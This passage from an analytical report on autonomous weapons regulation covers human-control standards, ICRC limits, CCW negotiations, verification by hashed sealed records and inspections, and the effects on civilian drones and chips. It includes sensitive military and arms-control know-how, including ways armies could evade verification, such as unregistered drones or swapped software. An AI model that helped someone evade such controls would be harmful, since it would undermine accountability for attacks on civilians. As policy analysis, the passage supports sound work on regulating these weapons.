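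After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the United States slowed the system down by requiring crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, who found that this change "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

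The harm done by delay depends on the target, however. A school building does not move, and neither do most of the bunkers, depots and headquarters on a list prepared for the first day of a war. A commander may want to hit hundreds of them at once for surprise, but could still have someone check recent images of each site beforehand. It is therefore much more reasonable to demand slower decisions for planned strikes on fixed sites than for missile defence. A single minimum review time for all attacks would be too long for missile defence and probably too short for planned strikes.

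US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A second system could help if it checked new images for signs that a military building had become a school. It would help much less if it used the same outdated record as the first, and the matching results might then make reviewers trust a wrong target more.

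Armed forces could also test whether their reviewers exercise real control. Airport security services insert false images of weapons among real X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A military headquarters could add known mistakes to the targets it shows reviewers during exercises, such as a clinic still listed as the depot it used to be. If reviewers approved most of these, their approval of real targets would mean little, however the manual described it. Kahn and colleagues note that the May 2025 version of the rolling text already asked states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Such tests would be one way to do that.

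These replies show that the standard can require more, but they do not ensure that anyone will insist on more, since the commanders who gain most from speed work for the governments that interpret the rule. Bode and Watts found that the norms emerging from air defence mostly go unnoticed until something fails. The loss of the aircraft in 2003 led to new firing rules for the Patriot, but not to a broader reassessment of whether armed forces should keep automating air defence.

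### Autonomy as a way to carry out intent

Some governments argue that people can have less direct control over a weapon without having less control overall. The United States has argued in Geneva that the main question is whether a machine helps commanders and operators carry out their intentions. A tired pilot, a jammed link or a frightened crew can each prevent that. If a drone's link is jammed, software that finishes the attack on a marked truck does what the pilot wanted, whereas a drone without it may crash into something else. The Vincennes case also supports this view, because the crew would have done better to rely on the machine.

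The Tornado is a good counterexample because the aircraft met every criterion the Patriot's software applied, yet no commander intended to shoot down an ally. A machine follows the instructions people have written down, and these match what people intend only in situations they foresaw. The match can be close when a ship defends itself against missiles in the open sea, but it is likely to be much worse near a village.

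Better sensors and software will probably reduce such mismatches. Governments that judge control by its results could then leave more of each attack to the machine, though those that want a person to decide whether to kill would still object. Both groups could keep using the phrase "control and human judgement" while armed forces gave people less and less to do.

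## How could a treaty be kept current and checked?

A duty of human control can lose its effect while its wording stays the same, and a fixed limit can go out of date. The main treaty proposals therefore combine the two. The duty covers weapons that the drafters did not foresee, and the limits specify more exactly what commanders may do. Such a treaty still needs a way to change its details, and governments need a way to check whether other countries' armed forces follow it.

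### The ICRC's bans and limits

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike. Before launch, they must therefore judge whether every strike it might make, anywhere in its search area and until it shuts down, would be lawful. They can do this only if strict limits leave few possible outcomes. The ICRC also treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. A user who expects ten strikes cannot justify one by the military value of the other nine, unless all ten serve a common aim such as destroying an air defence system.

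The ICRC would ban weapons if a user cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they have. It considers weapons that use machine learning and some swarms to be likely examples. Its case is strongest for software that changes after launch, because engineers can at least test software that stays fixed.

It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one raising a rifle to shoot may produce similar sensor data. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Better sensors might weaken this legal argument, but the ICRC also objects to such weapons on ethical grounds.

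All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within these limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- They may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of engagements.
- They may operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. Otherwise they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

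In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty wording for the two provisions it most wanted to add: a restriction to military objects by nature and a ban on targeting people. The restriction would exclude a bus, for example, which may carry soldiers in the morning and families in the afternoon. The ban would cover weapons with a target profile that represents people and weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that follows the law on anti-personnel mines. A tank with a crew inside would remain a permitted target, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini treat crewed vehicles like people.

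The ICRC's list contains no figures and no limits on weight or range. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC describes its approach to weapons law as "effects-based", so it starts from the harm a weapon is likely to do. The limit on civilian presence suits the test drone better than a cap on area does, because it distinguishes the empty desert from the busy district. But it would keep autonomous weapons out of almost every town. Read literally, it would even stop an air defence battery from firing automatically at missiles above a city, so drafters would probably need to add an exception.

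### What campaigners would add

Human Rights Watch expects its proposed general duty of human control to close loopholes in the treaty's other provisions and to guide how states interpret them. Suppose a manufacturer sold a drone that recognises rifles and argued that it attacks only military objects. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would probably cover the drone, since someone is usually holding the rifle. The general duty would give other states another reason to reject the manufacturer's argument, because nobody would have decided to use force against the person with the rifle.

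Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control sets a different test from the ICRC's. A simple drone might be entirely predictable and still fly for hours with no way for anyone to intervene. The ICRC could allow it under strict limits if it had a self-destruct mechanism, while Human Rights Watch might regard it as beyond control. In a January 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch was willing to accept the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control" if the ban itself was explicit.

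Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on weapons that target people. The campaign fears that negotiators will play down the wider importance of human control if talks focus on compliance with existing law. This is its main disagreement with governments such as the United States.

### Changing the details under consensus

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 adopted none of these designs. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". After Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument",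 without settling whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Consensus would continue to matter after a treaty was in force, although it affects each way of updating the treaty differently.

#### Technical annexes

Drafters can put details in an annex so that states can change them without reopening the main text. The CCW's landmine protocol has such an annex. If changes require consensus, however, a single government can keep an outdated figure in place, so it matters a great deal what happens when states fail to agree. Suppose an annex allowed drones to search for an hour without supervision, but the permission expired after five years. A state that worried about such drones could block its renewal, whereas without an expiry date that state would have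 to persuade every other party to withdraw the permission.

States could also agree by consensus to let a majority change the annex from then on. The chemical weapons convention lets its members vote, but the Russian government would not accept the word "negotiate", so it is unlikely to give up its veto.

An annex is probably safest if its numbers set how states show compliance, such as how many tests they must run, and do not define the banned weapon. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention work this way.

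#### Review meetings

A regular meeting helps only if states use it. The 2025 meeting of CCW parties was scheduled for three days, but organisers cut it to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and dealt with administrative matters, including the dates of the next GGE sessions.

States can tighten the CCW's rules, as they did for landmines, but that revision took 16 years. They adopted a protocol on mines in 1980, found it too weak and agreed on a stricter version in 1996, a year before the Ottawa Convention.

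Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also use Article 8 of the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots, it lets any party propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference follows if at least 65 parties agree. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties ready to negotiate in September, so they could probably convene a conference if they all supported this route. But they could not make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty.

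#### Guidance

Guidance is easier to revise because it is not legally binding. Article 36 suggests combining a broad legal duty of human control with a list of questions for the officials who review new weapons. The questions include what else might match the target profile, how long the weapon operates, what information it sends back and whether a commander can change its instructions after launch. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need to be limited to a smaller area or a shorter flight.

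Guidance within the CCW still needs consensus. A smaller group of states could write and update its own guidance without waiting for the rest. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to those states would have a reason to follow it, but armed forces outside the group could ignore it.

#### A new review after each software change

Of these mechanisms, only national legal reviews could keep pace with changes in software, because a ministry can conduct one without asking other governments. The ICRC considers a new review obligatory if a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. But whether a treaty can make such reviews a duty for every state depends partly on consensus. In a statement the United Nations transcribed in September, Türkiye stressed that it is not a party to the first Additional Protocol and that even provisions worded as "must" apply to each state only to the extent of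 its existing obligations.

Officials would not have to start again after every update. They could keep a fixed collection of images and run each new version of the software on it. If the software sees n different civilian vehicles and mistakes none of them for a tank, the reviewers can be 95% confident that its false-match rate is below about

p = 3 / n

Showing that the test drone's error rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 vehicles without a mistake, and showing that better software has a rate below 0.02% would take about 15,000. A computer could process that many images quickly, so a state would have little excuse for skipping the test. The result would be less reliable if the images came from one country's roads and the drone flew over another's.

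This method fails for drones that keep learning in the field. If 50 of them fly over different places, the army may soon have 50 untested versions.

### What an outsider can see

The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS would have required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, but it gave outsiders no role. This is common in arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre found that nearly 40% of agreements have no oversight.

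A treaty can work without inspectors. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect, although none of these has compliance measures. But armies give up little by obeying those bans, whereas autonomy could decide a battle between similar forces, so each side has more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Verification also matters for ratification. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) recalls that it was a major issue in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty.

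The main difficulty is that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that a person normally controls (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse because this would reveal too much. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, soldiers could upload a different version the next day.

Both kinds of rule are hard to check because a request for human approval, a boundary around the search area, a one-hour timer and a block on learning can all exist only in software. Altmann notes that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. By 2024, however, around 40 countries had armed drones and were unlikely to give them up.

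### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for systems that defend people against incoming projectiles, and would require a person to select each target and order each attack. Armed forces would prove this as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
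2. A computer calculates a hash of this record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. A sealed device known as a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes regularly, while the army keeps the records.
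5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the records of particular attacks, calculate the hashes again and compare them with those they collected.

The scheme answers part of the secrecy objection. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, so an enemy that stole the organisation's database would learn almost nothing about the fighting. By the time inspectors see a record, it should no longer help anyone on the battlefield, but some secrets last longer than a year. The video would still show how well the army's sensors work and how its operators choose targets, and it might show a war crime. If a government refused to hand over a record, inspectors could report the refusal but not prove what had happened.

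Inspectors could check a random sample of attack records instead of all of them. If 1% of a force's recorded attacks broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unlawful attack, even if the force had carried out a million attacks. This works only if unlawful attacks leave records and inspectors can recognise them. An army could keep some drones off the register and leave out the glass boxes that would record their attacks.

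A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record after the device sealed it, but the army could have staged the record. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. If the record is genuine, though, inspectors could see not only whether someone pressed a button but also how many seconds the operator spent on each target and what information was on the screen. They could therefore detect approvals too hurried to count as meaningful human control.

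Small attack drones are harder to check because they destroy themselves along with the target. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before the attack, so that the station could calculate and store both hashes. In Ukraine, however, jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds, so the record would be incomplete in the conditions that give armies the strongest reason to use autonomy.

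### Design requirements and inspections

A treaty could also regulate the weapon's controls. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that an operator should have to make one unmistakable movement to select a target whenever the choice is ambiguous, and another to start the attack. The operator and the commander could each carry a physical key, and the weapon would not work without both. The treaty might also ban brain-computer interfaces, because a passing thought is poor evidence of a decision. Stuart Russell proposes a stronger requirement, a gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit.

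Inspectors would have to open some weapons to check the wiring, and this could reveal how to jam or disable them. A government might cover everything except the firing circuit before letting inspectors look. Soldiers could add a connection after the inspectors had left, but rewiring thousands of drones takes much longer than sending them a file, and a captured drone would show the change.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, test, make, store and deploy remote-controlled or nearly autonomous weapons. They expect that militarily important autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard for a government to hide. Altmann adds that states could exchange photographs and measurements of their weapons and admit observers to exercises, as European states have done for tanks.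 Governments may object that these visits reveal how many weapons they have and where they keep them.

Inspections would probably work better for large aircraft and submarines than for drones as small as the 4-kilogram test drone. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, so a small workshop could develop a simple autonomous weapon without a test range that anyone would notice.

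Kallenborn puts more weight on what investigators can learn from the battlefield. Both Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones, and many fall where the other side can collect them. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and its targeting software. If it has no means of receiving commands, it probably flew without a pilot, although it might only have followed a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but this evidence will become weaker if ordinary processors can run the same software. Reactions too fast for a person, or swarms too large for the available operators, would also raise suspicion of autonomy.

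Investigators can examine a recovered drone without permission from the government that launched it, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. But armies can encrypt the drone's memory or program it to destroy itself. The people who find it usually belong to the other side and may have reason to tamper with it, so a neutral laboratory would have to establish who had handled it.

### The test drone under a combined treaty

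A treaty could require human control over every use of force and ban both target profiles of people and learning that changes what a weapon selects. It could apply the ICRC's limits to other autonomous weapons and require a new legal review after any software change that affected targeting. It could also require a sealed record of each launch, with the search area, time limit, target profile, a hash of the software and what the operator knew about civilians nearby. These records would extend Gubrud and Altmann's method to weapons they wanted to ban, including the test drone, because its operator does not choose the individual tank.

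| Use of the drone | Result | Clause that decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone in an empty desert | Allowed | Limits on targets, area, time and civilian presence | Launch record and recent images of the area |
| Original drone near a village | Unlawful | No civilians present | Flight log and independent images of the village |
| Update that targets people | Unlawful | Ban on target profiles of people | Software from a recovered drone |
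| Update that only adds learning | Unlawful if learning changes target selection | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Software before and after a flight |
| 100 original drones launched over a desert in two minutes | Possibly unlawful | General duty of human control | Launch records and planning documents |

In the desert, the drone would also need a radio link that let the operator stop it or, if that was not feasible, a mechanism that disabled it at the end of the flight. Near the village, the presence of civilians would be enough to rule out the launch, so the operator would not have to calculate how often the software mistakes a car for a tank.

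The ban on target profiles of people prohibits the full update, whatever the drone weighs and however well its operator understands it. Requiring a new review would not be enough on its own, since a ministry could review the update and approve it. The review would still help investigators if states had to deposit a hash of each approved version with the international organisation. An investigator who recovered a drone could then hash its software and compare the result with the deposited hashes, without the state having to publish its code. A mismatch would show that the drone was not carrying an approved version, perhaps because its software had changed as it learnt in the field. If the hashes matched, the investigator would still have to find out whether the approved version could target people.

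The launch of 100 drones at once would be the hardest case to investigate, because each drone might comply with every specific limit. Sealed records could show that one officer authorised them all in two minutes. That might be reckless, or the officer might have spent the previous week studying the area. Investigators would need the planning documents to tell the difference, and an army at war is especially unwilling to share them.

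## Would either kind of rule hold back civilian technology?

A company could turn the original test drone into a farm drone by replacing the explosive with a canister of herbicide and training the software to recognise weeds instead of tanks. Most of the other parts could stay the same. Governments that oppose new rules on autonomous weapons have long warned that such rules could hold back civilian machines like this one. That risk comes mainly from rules about parts, such as chips and cameras. Rules about weapons, or about how people use them, carry much less risk, although governments could enforce them in ways that affect civilian companies.

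### What governments fear

At the November 2019 Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, member states endorsed 11 guiding principles for their talks, listed in an annex to the meeting's *Final report* (2019). One is that the talks and any resulting measures "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". Under another, states that develop or acquire new weapons should consider the risk that these will spread or that terrorists will get them. The two principles can conflict because governments usually keep a technology from terrorists by restricting who may buy it.

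Russia has repeatedly raised the concern that rules on autonomous weapons could hold back civilian technology. In a 2017 working paper, it called the difficulty of separating civilian from military autonomous systems "an essential obstacle" to the discussion, Defense One (2017) reported. Russia also considered it hardly acceptable for the talks to "restrict the freedom to enjoy the benefits of autonomous technologies", as quoted in TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), the government asked for a definition that would not undermine research in peaceful robotics and AI. By June 2026, it was also objecting to "discriminatory export control mechanisms" and to any legal framework that restricted developing countries' equal access to AI (Russian Federation,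 2026).

Türkiye was more specific. In September 2026 its delegate asked that the GGE's elements leave legitimate research and industry alone, and said that the report should not require anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye exports armed drones, so the second request would protect its arms industry as well as its civilian one.

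Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) treats progress in civilian technology and access to it as separate questions. The organisation finds it implausible that a treaty would accidentally ban sensors, computers and algorithms. It adds that people from the technology sector had expressed no such concern, and that the ban on blinding lasers clearly had no impact on civilian technology. It takes the worry about access more seriously, because governments might label a technology "dual-use" (having both civilian and military uses) and then decide for political reasons who may have it.

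The comparison with lasers is imperfect. The ban on blinding laser weapons worked without controls on the supply of ordinary lasers, but governments might be tempted to restrict the supply of ordinary drones to enforce a treaty against small autonomous weapons.

Russia's argument does not fully support its conclusion either. In its 2026 paper, Russia describes AI technologies as neutral and asks for talks that focus on how armed forces apply them. A duty of human control over the use of force has that focus, yet Russia opposes making such a duty binding. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) even proposed that the talks cover fully autonomous dual-use systems along with military ones, which would bring the talks closer to civilian technology.

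### The same parts in a farm drone and a weapon

Nearly everything in the test drone has an ordinary civilian use.

| Part | In a civilian drone | In the test drone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Films crops, roofs or roads | Films vehicles |
| Navigation | Follows a delivery route or the rows of a field | Covers the search area |
| Recognition software | Finds weeds or a safe place to land | Compares vehicles with the target profile |
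| Small onboard computer | Runs the recognition software | Runs the recognition software |
| Airframe, motors and battery | Carry a parcel or herbicide | Carry an explosive |
| Warhead and fuze | None | Destroy the tank |

According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an Air University article, most of the development behind autonomous weapons has taken place in civilian projects such as self-driving cars and home automation. Armed forces need parts that are much more robust and better at resisting interference. Regulators could try to use this difference to tell military parts from civilian ones. The wind test in the American drone controls worked in a similar way, but delivery drones also have to fly in gusts, and officials dropped the test in August 2026.

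The onboard computer shows the problem most clearly. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) examines the V-BAT, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker, Shield AI, lists a computer that performs 100 trillion operations per second (100 TOPS). The specifications match the Jetson Orin NX, a module that Nvidia makes for robots and similar machines. The Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, uses another Jetson module. Military drones use such modest chips because, like civilian robots, they have little space or power to spare.

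In 2023 the United States set a score limit of 4,800 for chips exported to certain countries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues read this as 4,800 TOPS, 48 times the V-BAT's figure. The real gap is smaller, because the score multiplies TOPS by the number of bits in each operation. A 100-TOPS chip that works with 8-bit numbers scores at most 800, a sixth of the limit. The paper's conclusion still holds. To cover the V-BAT's computer, officials would have to lower the limit so far that it also covered the computers in many ordinary robots. The military and civilian modules are the same product, so no limit can cover one without the other.

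Suppose companies sell a million drones with this computer in a year, and armed forces turn 20,000 of them into autonomous weapons. A limit on the computer would cover 49 civilian drones for every weapon, while a duty of human control over the use of force would cover only the weapons. The farm drone could still find and spray weeds without anyone's approval, because the duty does not apply to a drone that attacks nobody.

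Technical limits can be just as harmless to industry if they apply only to weapons. A cap on attacks per launch would not affect farmers, and Stuart Russell's proposed gap between the computer and the firing circuit would not affect a drone without a firing circuit. Even a minimum weight for autonomous weapons would still allow a 4-kilogram delivery drone.

Enforcing a minimum weight could hold back civilian drones. A factory could make unarmed 4-kilogram drones, and an army could add explosives and new software later. To prevent this, a government might restrict all small drones with recognition software, including the farm drone.

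### How human control could affect civilian companies

Supporters of human control present it as a duty on the people who use weapons, but some versions also cover how the weapons are made. In its December 2025 text, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) asked states to take the rules into account when they design and develop autonomous weapons, to test the weapons realistically, and to reduce bias in data sets.

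A company that sold weed-recognition software to farmers would have had no duties under that text. If it also sold the software to a weapons manufacturer, the ministry reviewing the weapon would probably want test results and some information about the training images. The company could charge more to provide these or turn down the contract. A limit on the software's performance would be much harder to avoid, because it would apply regardless of the customer.

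The December text made some allowance for trade secrets by encouraging states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily and acknowledging commercial restrictions on proprietary information. States then removed the references to design and development in September 2026, so the concern is now about a future treaty, which campaigners want to be stricter. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, asked for the text's requirements on testing, review and bias to become legally binding.

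Türkiye's worry about source code would then matter more to companies that supply weapons makers. But inspectors who compared hashes of the software would not need to see the code.

Free software is a harder case, since its developers rarely know who uses it. In 2021 the Russian Federation placed responsibility for decisions to create autonomous weapons on states and on individuals, including developers and producers. That is reasonable for an engineer who knowingly builds a weapon, but not for someone who published a program for counting sheep and later learnt that an army had adapted it. A treaty could make this distinction by limiting developers' duties to weapons they knowingly help to build.

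The description of an autonomous weapon in the September elements could also cover civilian equipment. Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the description's focus on capability might turn networked sensors into components of a weapon. The farm drone would not be covered, even if someone could attach a grenade to it, because the description requires at least one weapon and the drone has none. The case of a commercial satellite that supplies images to an army's targeting network is less clear. If the satellite counted as a component, the army might have to examine it in a legal review. The satellite company would then have to answer questions, but it could keep operating.

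Russia's idea of human control could extend further into industry. In a 2024 submission, Russia listed control over the production of "separate elements" among the ways to keep a weapon under human control, and it repeated the point in 2026. Read broadly, this could put a camera factory under military supervision. But Russia would let each state choose its own methods, so other countries could ignore this one.

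Export controls are a more likely way for a duty of human control to affect civilian companies. Customs officers can't measure human control, so a state that wanted to keep unlawful autonomous weapons from being built abroad might restrict exports of their parts instead. It would have to list the cameras, chips and software it considered dangerous, and the list would soon include numerical limits. Even a treaty without technical limits could therefore lead governments to impose them on civilian products.

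Officials could instead consider who the buyer is and what they intend to do, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention protects the chemical industry by judging purposes. A farm cooperative could then buy drones that an arms dealer could not. But small companies have little means of investigating their customers, and a buyer can resell a drone within days. In 2021, Russia suggested leaving export controls to the forums that specialise in them. This would keep lists of parts out of the treaty, but governments could still adopt such lists elsewhere.

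### What export controls have done so far

According to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), the CCW's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028. Any effects of a weapons treaty on civilian technology are therefore still predictions. The best evidence comes from national export controls, which governments adopted without a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The American drone controls clearly affected ordinary products, because companies needed licences to export some fairly common civilian drones until officials relaxed the controls in 2026. This does not show how many sales the companies lost, since a licence requirement may delay a sale without preventing it. Ford's complaint that the missile regime kept its members out of a growing market is even weaker evidence of lost civilian sales, because it was partly about large military drones.

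Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China as economically disruptive but no real obstacle to autonomous weapons. They expected Chinese companies to produce an equivalent of the Jetson Orin NX soon. The restrictions may have better served other aims, such as slowing the development of large AI models. But limiting the fastest chips burdens civilian buyers and does almost nothing to stop small autonomous weapons.

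In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. It also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so much ordinary research should be unaffected. Exporters must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is too early to know whether the proposal will burden civilian companies beyond this paperwork.

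Governments also restrict people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the United States has barred some Chinese researchers from getting visas. They compare this with the expulsion of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States forced out early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocket programme. His case shows that such restrictions can strengthen the country they are meant to hold back, though one case can't show that they usually do.

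### Military demand for civilian research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry more about military AI itself than about treaties to restrict it. In 2024 they thought autonomous weapons might become central to warfare within five to ten years. Machine learning would then be a critical defence technology, and governments would have a reason to censor publications and restrict researchers' travel, as they once did with nuclear scientists. Governments could also draw universities and companies into weapons programmes.

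Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect these effects whether or not people keep the weapons under strict control. If they are right, requiring human control or capping the search area would do little to protect open research. A ban that made autonomous weapons less important to armies might do more.

Some of this had already happened when they wrote, but the broader restrictions were predictions. The United States had blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. In 2018, researchers from 30 countries protested against a new department at the South Korean university KAIST that merged academic and military research. That same year, Google cancelled a Pentagon contract after its employees protested.

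A second paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which a university laboratory has to follow military classification rules and publish less. Both are position papers that argue from examples and do not measure how much research governments have suppressed or redirected.

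The 2025 paper also describes a physical danger to civilian companies. If an army runs its targeting software in a commercial data centre, the centre may become a lawful target. The law of war allows attacks on civilian property that makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to specify when this applies to models, data and computers. They also fear that researchers could become targets if an army adapts their work. This goes too far, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and publishing a model is not doing so.

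To protect civilian research, their 2024 paper recommends regulating weapons research and military data sets but not general hardware and models. They argue that the quality of military data will be the main limit on how well autonomous weapons work. Regulating that data makes sense for the original test drone, because a farm has no use for thousands of images of tanks. It would work much less well for the more dangerous update that targets people, which could rely on civilian data such as the large collections of pedestrian images that makers of self-driving cars already have.

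### A definition based on technical behaviour

A good definition could keep most civilian products out of a treaty from the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that meaningful human control can provide one, because it has no measurable criteria for what counts as "meaningful" when events move quickly. They find the American standard of appropriate human judgement similarly hard to apply. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two conditions:

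- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- It uses machine learning to help make decisions about lethal force or to advise on them, with or without human oversight.

The farm drone would not meet the second condition. Both versions of the test drone would meet both conditions if their recognition software relied on machine learning. The Harpy would remain outside the definition because it tracks radars simply and predictably. The definition would include Maven, which advises people on targets, closing a gap in the September elements.

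But the first condition, that the weapon needs machine learning, ties the definition to one technology. The Patriot software that misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 used fixed criteria, not machine learning. A similar system today would escape the extra oversight, even though it could make the same error. A manufacturer could also install a crude back-up program and argue that the weapon does not need machine learning.

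The second condition could affect general-purpose AI if officers used it to advise on targets. Scale AI's Defense Llama, one of the systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, is a military version of a model that Meta released to the public. States would have to make clear that the oversight applied to the military version, not the original.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave the detailed standards to a permanent international forum. States would join voluntarily, and the standards would be easier to revise than a treaty. Members might agree, for example, on how well targeting software must perform in a climate it wasn't trained for. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. AI researchers would help write the tests and could point out requirements that would also burden civilian robots. Companies might use the same opportunity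 to ask for weaker tests, as American computer makers did when they pressed for higher export thresholds.

Russia would probably stay out of such a forum. In its 2026 paper, it calls forums with limited membership "destructive" and rejects terms such as reliability and explainability as too subjective to be useful in the talks.
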